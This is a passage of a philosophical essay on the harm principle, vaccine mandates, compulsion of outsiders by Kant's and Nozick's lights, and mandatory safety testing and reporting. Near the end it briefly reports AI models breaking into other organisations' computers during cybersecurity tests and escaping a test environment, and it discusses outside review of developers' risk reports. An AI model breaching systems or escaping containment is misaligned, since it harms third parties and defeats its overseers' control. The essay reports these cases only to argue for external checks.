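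One more refuser harms other people only by catching the disease and passing it on. The chance of catching it is the number of later cases divided by the number of people who are not immune. A refuser who catches it starts a chain of cases as long, on average, as the first case did. The last column of the table is the chance of catching the disease multiplied by the average length of that chain.

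| Share immune | *R* | Later cases per outbreak | Chance that the refuser catches it | Extra cases among other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 per 800,000 outbreaks |
| 80% | 0.8 | 4 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 per 12,500 outbreaks |
| 76% | 0.96 | 24 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 417 outbreaks |

The same refusal is about 1,900 times more dangerous to others when immunity is at 76 percent than at 95 percent. If another 10,000 people refused, immunity would fall from 76 to 75 percent, each case would infect one other person on average, and outbreaks could become very large. These figures assume that everybody in the city mixes at random. If refusers mostly meet one another, immunity among them may be far below the city's average, and the risk to others from one more refusal would be higher than in the table.

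In *Herd Immunity and the Harm Principle*, Justin Bernstein (2026) argues that one person's refusal of a vaccine makes too little difference to count as harm. He is criticising *Inducing Immunity?*, a 2024 book in which Roland Pierik and Marcel Verweij defend vaccine mandates on Mill's harm principle. A malicious person who takes a sledgehammer every night to a well that some neighbours are building harms them. Bernstein argues that refusing a vaccine is different, because herd immunity will survive one refusal and fail only if many people refuse.

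Pierik and Verweij had anticipated this objection, arguing that each refusal leaves a weakness that nobody else can fix. Bernstein answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that sends a negligible electric current to their victims, who suffer agony from the total. If each button worked only with one particular torturer's thumbprint, nobody else could supply a missing torturer's current, but that current would still be negligible.

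The example shows that being irreplaceable doesn't turn a negligible contribution into a harmful one. But it also makes Bernstein's position harder to accept, since hardly anyone would want the police to leave each torturer alone because his own current made no difference. Bernstein could say that the torturers, unlike people who refuse vaccines, mean to cause pain. However, Blunden's senders of code don't mean to cause anything, and it still seems permissible to stop them once a website is in danger.

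Bernstein also accepts that an act can be harmful because it carries a high enough risk, as drunk driving does even when nobody is hurt. His dispute with defenders of mandates is therefore partly about how large the risk is. In the city that is 95 percent immune, he is surely right that one refusal imposes too little risk to justify force. At 76 percent, whether force is justified would depend on how deadly the disease is and how often it reaches the city.

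Mill's principle can also be read more broadly, so that the state may restrict any kind of act if the restriction prevents harm, even when no single act is harmful. Bernstein grants that this reading would support mandates, but he doubts that it is still liberal. Conservatives have claimed that same-sex relationships cause social decay, and some feminists have claimed that pornography, taken as a whole, harms women. On the broad reading, each group could demand a ban by alleging a collective harm. White (2026) similarly argues in *Free Riding on the Harm Principle* that people find Mill's principle hard to resist in its basic form, but that Pierik and Verweij rely on a controversial version that does not deserve the same automatic support.

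Verweij and Pierik (2026), in *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, deny that their idea of harm could justify illiberal policies. They have a fair case on infection. Measles is a bodily injury that passes from one person to another by a known route, and researchers can estimate how many cases a fall in vaccination will cause. Nobody has shown that same-sex relationships cause comparable harm. But this defense of vaccine mandates relies on the evidence, and it leaves open how much evidence a government needs before it may restrict a harmless act to prevent a collective harm.

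In *An Argument for Compulsory Vaccination* (2020), Alberto Giubilini notes that someone may accept the clean hands principle yet doubt that the state should enforce it. If only preventing harm can justify force, and making one person comply prevents hardly any, it is unclear what justifies forcing that person. Giubilini thinks that harm to others justifies compulsory vaccination where herd immunity does not exist, but that a further reason is needed where it does.

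One answer is that a state adopts a rule for thousands of people rather than dealing with refusers one at a time, and the rule may prevent an epidemic even though no single application of it would. This seems a good reason to have the rule, but a refuser can still reply, as Schmidtz did on behalf of honest holdouts, that a benefit to the whole population does not by itself justify using this person to produce it.

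### The risks of ordinary life

Almost everything people do imposes some risk on others. Drivers sometimes kill pedestrians, and people with colds can infect others when they go shopping. A state that used force against every risk would forbid ordinary life, so the argument needs a way to decide which risks to forbid.

The size of a risk does not by itself settle whether people may impose it on others. Brennan compares ordinary driving with planting a bomb that has a one in 10,000 chance of exploding. A lifetime of driving could well be more dangerous to other people than the bomb, but only the bomb is plainly intolerable. Brennan therefore borrows a test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, under which it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if this is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Permission to drive benefits nearly everyone,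 including most of the people whom drivers endanger, while permission to plant bombs would benefit nobody.

Bernstein attacked this part of the argument first. Bernstein (2017), in *The Implications of Libertarianism for Compulsory Vaccination*, raises two objections.

- Brennan decides which risks are unacceptable by asking whether allowing them makes people better off. But libertarians hold that the state may not restrict liberty to make people better off, so they cannot use this test.
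- If the state may forbid small contributions to a collective risk, it may forbid much else that libertarians want to protect. One fuel-inefficient car does negligible damage to the environment, but millions of them do a great deal. Brennan's principle would let the state ban their sale.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because Hansson's test requires a system of risks to benefit each person exposed to it, so raising the total benefit is not enough. A libertarian might use the test to work out which risks people have a right not to bear, and then allow force only to protect that right. But this raises the problem of the honest holdout in another form. Someone who never drives and would rather live without cars gains little or nothing from a system that permits driving, so on a strict reading of the test, drivers may not endanger that person at all.

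The second objection troubles only libertarians. Most liberals already accept limits on car exhaust and would take Bernstein's example as a sign that the principle works. Bernstein himself concludes that if a deep commitment to liberty means letting herd immunity collapse, people should give up that commitment.

Hansson's test may permit some refusals. Where immunity is high, a rule that lets people decline a vaccine gives everybody a choice about their own body at very little risk to anyone, and many vaccinated people might still value that choice. Where immunity is near the level needed for herd immunity, the same rule could expose everyone to an epidemic, and far fewer people would gain from it. The test therefore leads to roughly the same conclusion as Blunden's argument, although it can also take into account how serious the disease is and how burdensome the precaution is.

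In *The Case against compulsory vaccination* (2024), Steinhoff argues that the libertarian argument rests on a confusion between material and statistical threats. He holds that people may use harsh measures to defend against a material threat, but not to prevent a merely statistical one. A person with smallpox who is about to enter a crowded room seems to be a material threat, whereas a healthy unvaccinated person only belongs to a group whose members are more likely to become infected.

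Steinhoff's distinction is a good reason for milder measures, but it would be hard to live without any compulsion against statistical threats. In *Jacobson*, the US Supreme Court gave the example of a seemingly healthy traveller who arrives on a ship that has had yellow fever or cholera on board. Officials may hold the traveller until an inspection shows that the danger has passed. But quarantine is temporary and leaves the body as it was, whereas nobody can undo an injection. When the risk is slight, a five-dollar fine is easier to justify than either.

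All these tests assume that somebody can estimate the risk, which may not be possible for a new technology or an operator that nobody has inspected.

### People who accept the risk or could avoid it

Mill's principle protects people who have not consented to a risk. Boxers cannot complain of an ordinary punch, and a hockey player who knows that opponents play without helmets has accepted any effect this has on the game. People who refuse a vaccine may likewise have accepted the risk of catching the disease from one another.

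In an example from Blunden, a person who has chosen not to be vaccinated catches a disease and passes it to a second person who made the same choice. The second passes it to a third, who could not have the vaccine. Blunden points out that neither refuser alone was enough to infect the third person. But if either had been vaccinated, this chain would have ended before it reached anyone who had not chosen the risk. Only the third person has a strong complaint, and it is against both refusers.

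Suppose that nine in ten people without immunity in the imaginary city had chosen not to be vaccinated. At 76 percent immunity, one more refusal would then add a case among people who had not chosen the risk only about once in 4,170 outbreaks. Such cases would be more frequent if many of the unvaccinated were children, who have not chosen the risk because their parents usually decide for them.

The board offered free vaccination in Cambridge, so Jacobson might have argued that anyone who feared infection could get vaccinated. The evidence before the Supreme Court gave this argument some support. An encyclopedia article in the court's footnotes describes an epidemic of 1870–71 in Chemnitz, Germany. Smallpox infected 46 percent of the unvaccinated residents who had not had it before (2,643 of 5,712) and 1.8 percent of the vaccinated residents (953 of 53,891). The two groups may have differed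 in other ways, but the gap is very large.

Even so, nearly a thousand vaccinated people in Chemnitz fell ill. Others cannot be vaccinated, and Massachusetts exempted children whom a doctor had certified as unfit. These people could protect themselves only by avoiding others, perhaps for years, which is a far heavier burden than vaccination is for most adults. The complaint against refusers is therefore strongest where a precaution often fails or many people cannot use it. If a vaccine were safe for everyone and protected everyone who had it, refusers could endanger only one another and their children. The same would be true of a vaccine that prevented illness but not transmission.

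### Who pays for the accident

A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet rarely injures anyone else, but defenders of helmet laws often argue that other people pay the hospital bill. *A Broader Liberty* (Gostin and Gostin, 2009) quotes an American court that upheld such a law. From the moment of the injury, the court wrote, "society picks the person up off the highway", takes him to a municipal hospital and may end up supporting his family. The judges could not understand how the rider thought that "only he himself is concerned".

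If this counts as harm, Mill's principle protects very little, because any activity that risks injury or illness is likely to cost somebody else money. Gostin and Gostin point out that obesity led to $75 billion in medical spending in the United States in 2003, and that taxpayers financed about half of all medical costs. The argument for helmets would therefore also support rules about what people eat, and could equally be used against skiing or staying up late. Gostin and Gostin think that the government probably has a legitimate interest in these costs, but that cost alone may not be enough to override liberty.

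They favour many rules that protect people from themselves and do not oppose helmet laws, but they object to the cost argument because it hides the real reason for such rules. Christensen (2022), in *Harm and Helmets*, goes further and denies that people who take such risks harm others at all. Even if they did, Christensen argues, it would not follow that the state should make them safer, unless it also wanted to protect them for their own sake. A government that cared only about the cost could require riders to buy insurance or pay a fee, and let them ride without helmets. Christensen also warns that treating accidents as a burden on taxpayers encourages people to blame the victims.

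The cost argument can even count against helmet laws. Suppose that a rider's death costs the public $20,000, while a rider who survives with a severe brain injury needs $2 million of publicly funded care. A helmet that saved a rider's life but left him with such an injury would increase public spending, so a government concerned only with cost would have a reason to discourage helmets. Supporters of helmet laws would reject that conclusion, which suggests that saving money is not their main concern.

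The public also creates part of the cost by choosing to pay for everyone's treatment. It has good reasons for this, but a rider who never asked for the arrangement might object to losing a freedom because of it, much as the non-union workers objected to a service they could not decline. The objection is weaker if the rider would expect an ambulance after a crash.

*Kantian political philosophy, coercion, and public health* (2025) notes that some writers count the extra demand that unvaccinated people place on a health system as an indirect harm to other patients. If two patients need the last intensive care bed and one could have avoided needing it, the other may die for lack of it. Such a death is much closer to the harm that worried Mill than a slightly higher tax bill is. But the risk of it justifies compulsion only while beds are short, and only if the precaution would free enough of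 them to matter.

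## Outsiders whose safety nobody can check

If no outsider has ever inspected a plant, its neighbours cannot know how dangerous it is, even if the owner runs it perfectly. Immanuel Kant thought that neighbours without a common law may force one another to accept one, even if nobody has yet done any harm. Robert Nozick had much less sympathy for governments and reached a narrower conclusion. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people may stop outsiders from using methods on them that nobody has shown to be reliable, provided they compensate the outsiders for the disadvantage this causes.

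### Kant's lawless neighbour

In section 42 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant argued that people who cannot avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature, which has no common laws, courts or police, and enter a legal order together. He had put the point more sharply in a note to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). If you and I share a legal order, he argued, I may treat you as an enemy only if you have actually injured me. But a neighbour who stays outside all common laws takes away my security just by staying outside them, so I may require him either to enter a legal order with me or to move away.

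*Three Defects in the State of Nature* (Ripstein 2009) explains that Kant's argument does not depend on anybody's bad intentions. Kant did cite a Latin maxim that presumes everyone bad until they give security to the contrary, but he thought the argument held "no matter how good and right-loving" people might be. Suppose that two farmers have no court or police between them. If the first leaves the second's crops alone without any assurance of the same treatment, he keeps his own crops only as long as the second farmer wishes. Even if the second is kind and never takes anything, the first is still at his mercy. Kant denied that anyone has a duty to live on those terms, or to wait for "bitter experience" before acting.

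Ripstein contrasts this with a problem Thomas Hobbes described, in which nobody keeps an agreement first for fear that the other side will not. The hockey player who would wear a helmet if the others did has Hobbes's problem, which would disappear if he could be sure that they would wear theirs. Kant's problem would remain even if the second farmer were certain to behave well, because the first farmer still could not enforce his rights.

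Kant's duty to enter a society holds only between people who cannot avoid affecting one another. It is the third of three precepts he adapted from the Roman jurist Ulpian. The second is to wrong nobody, even if this means avoiding all society. The third is to enter a society in which each person can keep what is theirs, if one cannot avoid associating with others. The neighbour may therefore move away instead. An operator on a distant river would not have this duty to the ten operators. But if its worst accident could poison every river, it could not escape the duty by moving.

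Kant's argument gives only limited support to a safety scheme. According to Ripstein, the part about assurance covers only property, contracts and other acquired rights. People may defend their own bodies without a state, so the argument applies to the farmer's crops but not to his lungs. The note in *Toward Perpetual Peace* concerns security more generally and seems to support a safety scheme better.

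The neighbour must also enter a legal order rather than a private association, which has only the powers its members give it. On Ripstein's reading of Kant, nobody may force others into an arrangement just because it benefits them. If eight of ten operators form a safety scheme, they therefore cannot cite Kant to make the other two join. If all ten already live under the same legislature and courts, the two outsiders have done what Kant required. The legislature may still decide to inspect their plants, using authority it already has.

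### The peaceful outsider

Simmons, who defends Locke's view that people may stay out of political society, doubts that Kant has shown even this much. Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, quotes Simmons's complaint that Kant "never explains very clearly" why people must leave the state of nature rather than just respect one another's rights. A farmer who has never touched his neighbour's crops, and never will, has respected the neighbour's rights, and it is hard to say whom he has wronged. The neighbour may dislike depending on the farmer's goodwill, but the farmer caused that dependence only by living there.

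A Kantian can reply that goodwill doesn't settle where people's rights end. Two well-meaning farmers may honestly disagree about a boundary, and each will then think the other is trespassing. Ripstein argues that neither has a duty to yield, because one person's judgment cannot be a law for another. They therefore need a court to settle the boundary.

This reply is good where rights are uncertain, but weak in the case of a hermit whose plot everybody agrees is his. Many safety disputes are more like the disputed boundary. An operator who means no harm may have a faulty valve, and until somebody inspects it, neither the operator nor the people downstream can tell whether the plant is endangering them.

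### Nozick's independents

Nozick started from Locke's view, so he could not use Kant's argument, and he had already rejected the principle of fair play. He imagined a place with no state, where people pay private agencies to protect their rights and one agency comes to dominate. A few "independents" refuse to deal with it. If an independent thinks one of the agency's clients has robbed him, he tries the case himself and punishes the client.

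The agency could keep independents off its clients' land, but Nozick pointed out that some might be able to retaliate from a distance. It could also let them act and then penalise any who punished the wrong person, but by then an innocent client might be dead. He argued that the agency may step in earlier.

1. Anyone may resist an unreliable or unfair procedure, such as a verdict based on tea leaves.
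2. Anyone about to undergo a procedure has a right to information showing that it is reliable and fair, or at least no worse than others in use. Without that information, they may resist.
3. People can authorise an agency to exercise these rights for them.
4. The agency may therefore forbid independents to punish its clients by procedures that it finds unreliable or knows too little about. It may penalise an independent who does so even if the client was guilty, just as someone who plays Russian roulette on another person has imposed a risk even if the gun does not fire.
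5. The ban leaves independents unable to deter clients from wronging them, although they might never have punished an innocent person. The clients must compensate them for this disadvantage. The cheapest way is usually to protect them against the agency's own clients, for a reduced fee if they cannot afford the full one.

This justification does not depend on how many people are on each side. Nozick held that a group has only the rights its members already had separately, and that nobody has a right to do something "provided 51 percent or 85 percent" of the others agree. A lone independent has the same right to resist the agency's procedures if they are unreliable, but the agency gets its way because it is stronger.

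The agency may forbid the independents to use certain procedures on its clients, but it may not force them to become clients. They can refuse its protection and settle quarrels among themselves however they like. An independent who can show that his procedure is reliable may still punish clients. Nozick denied that the agency may insist on approving every procedure in advance, since no individual has that right. If individuals did, a criminal could escape punishment by approving of nobody's procedure. But he expected the agency to publish a list of approved procedures, and thought it would take "a brave soul indeed" to use one that wasn't on it. In practice, an independent would probably need the agency's approval.

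Clients might feel safer still if the agency could stop people from joining a rival that might one day overpower it. Nozick thought this would go too far. He argued that you may stop someone from spinning a roulette wheel that has a 2.5 percent chance of doing you as much damage as a war, but you may not stop a neighbour from acquiring weapons that create the same chance of a war, because the harm would depend on the neighbour's later decision to attack.

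Kant would let you require this neighbour to accept common laws at once, whatever he was likely to decide. Nozick would let you act only if what the neighbour is doing now is dangerous even if he makes no further wrong decision. An untested valve at a plant might justify action, but the possibility that the plant's owner will turn malicious would not. Nozick's rule protects outsiders from much coercion based on suspicion, but people who have to wait can find that the neighbour has become too strong to resist. Nozick saw this difficulty and replied only that it was "not absurd" to make them wait.

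### When ignorance is a reason to stop someone

An independent might protest that the client he is punishing is guilty, and that it is not his fault if the agency doesn't know. Nozick answered that if you know an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, you may not do it until you have put yourself in the best feasible position to find out and have found that the condition holds. Punishing people violates their rights unless they are guilty, so anyone who wants to punish must first establish guilt.

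The principle covers fewer activities than it might seem to. People need a special justification to punish someone, but not normally to open a bakery. Discharging treated waste into drinking water is more like punishment, because it would be wrong if the treatment did not work. The operator should therefore be able to show that it does. But neighbours cannot close a bakery merely because nobody has proved that the smell of bread is harmless. New technologies are harder to judge because it may be unclear which case they resemble. Since ignorance would otherwise justify stopping almost anything, people who want to stop a new technology should probably have some evidence that it could do serious harm, even if they cannot say how likely that harm is.

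Nozick also asked who must know that a procedure is reliable. Some people trust only tea leaves, and others cannot follow a technical explanation. If an outsider had to convince every one of them, anybody could stop him by refusing to learn. Nozick answered that making the information publicly available is enough, because people are then in a position to know. He left open who should bear the burden of proof. It seems fair for operators to prove facts that only they can easily discover, such as the state of their own valves. People who want a ban should have to show that such plants can be dangerous.

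This argument applies to honest holdouts as well as free riders. An operator that gains nothing from the river scheme may still have to show that its discharge is safe. But once it has, the argument is no reason to make it join or pay dues.

### Who decides what is safe enough

People who have all the information may still disagree about how much risk to accept. In Nozick's example, stricter safeguards in criminal trials make people less likely to be punished for something they did not do, but more likely to become victims, because more criminals go free. People weigh these dangers differently, and Nozick doubted that any natural law could settle who was right. He concluded that people must tolerate procedures in the "neighborhood" of their own and may forbid only far riskier ones.

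The same rule would suit a safety scheme. If each member's plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious leak each year, the members could hardly forbid an outsider's plant with a chance of 1 in 900, but they could forbid one with a chance of 1 in 20. The rule doesn't set an exact threshold between these figures.

Who applies the rule also matters. Nozick predicted that the agency would have a "strong tendency" to find other procedures unreliable or unfair, even when they were the same as its own. The agency claims only the right to act correctly, which everybody has, but it alone is strong enough to act on its own opinion of what is correct. A safety scheme could behave in the same way, especially if its members compete with the outsiders. For example, eight operators might keep rejecting their two rivals' filters even when the filters were adequate.

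Kant has a better answer to this problem, which is for a legislature to set standards for everybody and a court to apply them. The court may make mistakes, but its decision is final because it has public authority to decide for all. Ripstein notes that people must take reasonable care, not just try their best, since otherwise your safety would depend on my abilities. By the same reasoning, the outsider's duties can't depend on what the neighbours happen to think.

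Varden thinks Nozick should have reached a similar conclusion. She argues that if people have rights to proper procedures, individuals cannot also have a natural right to enforce their own rights, so only a state can enforce rights without wronging anyone. Many libertarians would reject this argument. The eight operators might well have allies in the legislature, but the outsiders could at least vote for legislators and challenge the state's inspectors in court.

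### Compensation for being stopped

Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid an action because it might harm them must compensate those they restrict for any disadvantage this causes. His main example is an epileptic who is not allowed to drive. He might have driven all his life without hurting anybody, but nobody can tell in advance which drivers will turn out harmless. "Why should he bear the full burden of our inability?" Nozick asked. The payment covers only the disadvantage, so if a car would have cost the epileptic $4,000 a year and taxis cost $6,000, the people who benefit from the ban owe him $2,000.

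Nozick did not think that everyone who loses from a ban deserves compensation. In his view, you owe nothing to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, and people who live near a factory need not compensate its owner for the loss of an efficient but very risky process. He first tried to separate ordinary activities, such as driving, from unusual ones, but almost any activity is ordinary under some description. Russian roulette, for example, is also a way of having fun. He therefore asked whether a ban leaves someone disadvantaged compared with the normal situation. It might if they have no other way to earn a living. A manufacturer with other profitable processes is not disadvantaged, even if the ban reduces its profits, so most large companies would probably receive little or nothing.

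One objection to the principle is that people need not pay for forbidding an activity if they have a right to forbid it, and should not forbid it otherwise. Nozick called this dilemma "too short" because people might have a right to forbid something only on the condition that they pay.

Varden argues that this reply fails because compensation is either unnecessary or inconsistent with Nozick's commitment to voluntary agreement. If independents have no right to use unreliable procedures, a ban takes nothing from them that they were entitled to. If they do have that right, it is hard to see how money could replace their consent. This is a serious problem for Nozick, who wanted to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, but less serious for people who do not insist on consent. They can say that the epileptic has done nothing wrong and that others gain from the ban, so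 those others should in fairness share the burden. Some familiar rights also depend on payment, such as a government's right to take land for a road if it compensates the owner.

The need to compensate outsiders also discourages excessive bans. Nozick observed that if a ban would disadvantage outsiders more than it benefited everyone else, those who benefited would not be willing to pay for it. Suppose stopping an untested process is worth 2 to each of eight operators and disadvantages two outsiders by 10 each. The eight would not pay 20 for a benefit of 16. But what people can pay depends on their wealth, so a poor village may be unable to compensate the plant that endangers it. Each person who benefits would also like the others to pay, which is another collective-action problem.

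Outsiders cannot demand more than their loss, however much their neighbours fear them. Nozick compared demanding more to blackmail, because a blackmailer's silence leaves the victim no better off than if the two had never met. This comparison would support paying the last holdout on the river no more than its loss, but only if its plant is dangerous, because a holdout that merely declines to help is not charging anyone for relief from a threat.

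### What a testing scheme would owe outsiders

Suppose the law requires every plant on the river to pass the scheme's safety test. The best argument for applying this requirement to outsiders combines Nozick's limits with Kant's insistence on a public judge. Officials would have to publish the standard in advance and hold the scheme's own members to it. Outsiders could take the test without joining, or use a form of equivalent compliance by showing through other evidence that they were just as safe. Officials would also have to give them a result by a set deadline, because testing them indefinitely would amount to a ban.

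Nozick discussed what the agency owes an independent when it delays a punishment he wants to carry out, so that it can investigate his unfamiliar procedure. If the procedure turns out to be reliable, the agency must compensate him in full. Otherwise, it need only make up for any disadvantage. The table extends this reasoning to an outsider's plant.

| Cost | Who should bear it |
|---|---|
| Repairing a dangerous plant | The outsider |
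| The test itself | The outsider, up to the cost of careful checks of its own, and the members beyond that |
| Closing the plant for a test that it passes | The members |
| Closing the plant for a test that it fails | The outsider, unless this leaves it seriously disadvantaged |
| Dues, lobbying and research unrelated to the plant's own risk | The members |

A safe plant that lost $300,000 while waiting for its result would thus get the whole sum back from the members. This would give the members a reason to want quick tests and avoid asking for needless closures. It could also be very expensive, because if a hundred plants closed for testing and only five failed, the members would have to compensate the other ninety-five. Testing plants while they ran would avoid much of this cost, but it would be too dangerous where the first accident might be a catastrophe.

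## How refusing to test or report differs from harming others

When a plant's first accident might be a catastrophe, people downstream have good reason to want it tested before it runs. But the danger to them comes from the plant, not from its owner's refusal to join a safety scheme. An owner might stay out and run a safe plant, or join and run a dangerous one. Whether the harm principle supports compulsion therefore depends on what the owner refuses to do. Refusing to join may endanger nobody, while refusing a test may endanger third parties, people outside the group of possible members.

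### The danger is in the plant

Suppose that each of the ten operators' plants has a 0.1 percent chance of a disastrous leak each year if tested and a 2 percent chance if not, and that a leak at one plant doesn't affect the others. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster in a year.

| Untested plants | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| One | 2.9% |
| Two | 4.7% |
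| All ten | 18.3% |

A single untested plant nearly triples the risk to the people downstream. The case for compelling operators to test is in one respect stronger than the case for compelling vaccination, because each untested plant adds 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to that risk, whatever the other nine operators do. Where most people are immune, one more vaccine refusal adds very little risk, which is why Brennan needed an argument about taking part in a collective harm.

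But these figures depend on testing and repair, not on membership. If the refuser tests its plant equally well in private and repairs any faults, the chance of a disaster returns to 1.0 percent. If a member takes the scheme's test but ignores the result, the chance stays at 2.9 percent even though everybody has joined.

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill added that even actual or probable damage to others does not always justify interference. But he called trade "a social act" and thought that rules about sanitary precautions or dangerous workplaces raise few questions of individual liberty. He thought governments should usually leave producers alone because this leads to cheaper and better goods, not because producers have a right to it. An operator that objects to a safety test would therefore do better to argue that the test is useless or too expensive than to appeal to its liberty.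 Mill did warn that governments can abuse the power to prevent harm far more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some offence easier to commit.

### Whether anyone can trust a private test

The strongest reply to the private tester is that nobody else knows whether the test was any good. Unusually clear evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared this system with a reformed one in an experiment on 473 plants.

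Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but 59 percent did. They placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, but independent measurements found only 19 percent there. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some of the tests.

For 233 of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings, and auditors did not know in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement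 did not come from hiring better people. The dirtiest plants also cut their pollution.

The experiment's results are a strong reason not to take an operator's own certificate at face value, but they are not a reason to make anyone join a scheme. The false reports came from inside a compulsory scheme to which every plant already belonged. The reform worked by taking the choice of auditor away from the plants and checking the auditors' work, and an operator who refuses to join a scheme could still accept both conditions. Members who test one another have a similar conflict of interest and need the same checks.

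Neighbours who think the refuser's private test is equally likely to be sound or worthless should put the chance of a leak at the refuser's plant at 1.05 percent, and the chance of at least one disaster on the river at 1.9 percent. The refuser can remove this doubt by letting an outsider repeat the test. An operator that refuses this is asking people downstream to bear a risk for its own convenience, unless the outsider might steal a valuable secret.

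Developers that test honestly can still miss incidents. In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic searched 141,006 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic later reported that in August it came across a fourth incident, which its search had missed, while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Preparing for the outside check led Anthropic to the incident before METR had looked at the records.

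Outside checks are weaker if they depend on the consent of the company under review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review. Anthropic did neither, but a company with worse results might have. For a second review, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers could not have learned of that disagreement from the company's own assessment.

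### Waiting for the result

An untested plant that runs for three months while it waits for a test has about a 0.5 percent chance of a disastrous leak, compared with 0.025 percent for a tested plant. The argument for keeping it shut until it is tested is therefore the same as the argument for the test, except that the danger avoided is smaller and the burden may be much greater. A fine afterwards may be enough if a leak would do limited damage that the operator could pay for, but no later penalty could make up for a leak that poisoned the river for a generation.

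Mill discussed a similar choice between precautions in the sale of poisons, which people may buy for murder but usually buy for useful purposes. He accepted a warning label, since any buyer would want to know that a substance was poisonous. He also accepted a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. But he rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain.

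Mill preferred a register of poison sales to requiring buyers to get a medical certificate. A test that a plant must pass before it opens is more like the certificate, so his reasoning seems to favour letting the plant run and keeping good records. But a register works by making poisoners afraid of getting caught, and that fear can't stop a faulty valve from causing an accident. Mill's preference for records is therefore more persuasive for deliberate misuse than for accidents.

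Mill also argued that an officer may seize someone who is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, if there is no time for a warning. If the bridge is only possibly unsafe, the officer should warn the person and let them decide. This would be a good argument for letting an operator take the risk of a leak if only the operator could be hurt. But here the people downstream bear the risk, and nobody has asked them whether they accept it.

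### Silence about a danger

A report differs from a test because it mostly gives other people useful information. An operator that keeps its accident records private usually leaves its neighbours no worse off than before. In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill accepted that people can cause evil by inaction, but he thought compulsion required much more caution in such cases. He wrote that making people answer for failing to prevent evil, rather than for doing it, is "comparatively speaking, the exception". He accepted compulsory testimony in court, which is probably his closest example to a safety report.

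Failing to help can still do more damage than harming. Suppose an operator with a safe plant discovers that the other nine plants use a defective valve. Each of the nine has a 2 percent chance of a disastrous leak until its owner replaces the valve. If the operator warns the owners and they replace the valves, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 16.7 percent to 1.0 percent. By comparison, one untested plant among nine tested ones adds only 1.9 percentage points. The owner of the untested plant still has more to answer for, even though less is at stake, because that owner creates a danger while the silent operator only leaves one in place.

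On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 descended too early on the way to Dulles airport near Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided hitting the same mountain six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but there was no accepted way to warn other airlines quickly. After the crash, the FAA set up a confidential reporting system run by NASA.

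The case shows how valuable a report can be, but not that United did anything wrong, since it had told the regulator. A warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, one contributing factor to the crash was that the agency had known about confusing air traffic terminology for several years but had not resolved it in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

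Sometimes, though, a report reaches someone who can use it to help people the reporter has never heard of. Anthropic searched its records only because its competitor OpenAI had disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic announced its findings nine days after that disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion.

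Silence about a known danger seems to become a wrong in the following cases.

- The danger comes from the silent operator's own activity. If a tank is leaking and the operator doesn't tell the waterworks, which could have closed its intake, the silence is part of how the leak hurts people.
- The operator has misled those at risk, for example by selling them the defective valve as sound, or by publishing its good test results and hiding the bad ones.
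- The danger is grave, a warning would cost little, and nobody else is in a position to give it. Mill thought that people could be made to answer for failing to save a life when this was obviously their duty, and a warning is often an easier way to save one than pulling somebody out of a river.

Someone could object that these cases leave out the reports that matter most, because an operator often can't tell that it has found a danger. One cracked valve looks like bad luck, and nobody will notice a pattern that points to a defect, such as cracked valves at five plants, unless all five operators report. This is a good argument for routine reports, but an operator with one cracked valve has not endangered anyone by keeping quiet, so a duty to report it has to rest on fair play or on Mill's exception for necessary joint work. That duty is easier to accept if a report demands no more than an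 entry in the poison seller's register.

### When one refusal matters most

How much a refusal matters also depends on how individual precautions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes goods that depend on the sum of everyone's contributions from goods that depend only on the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). The table shows how much safety a group of ten operators gets in each case if each contributes 5 units of care, and if two of them cut back to 1.

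| What safety depends on | Example | All contribute 5 | Two contribute only 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | Keeping pollution out of a river | 50 | 42 |
| The weakest link | A flood wall that each owner builds along their own land | 5 | 1 |
| The best performer | The search for an antidote | 5 | 5 |

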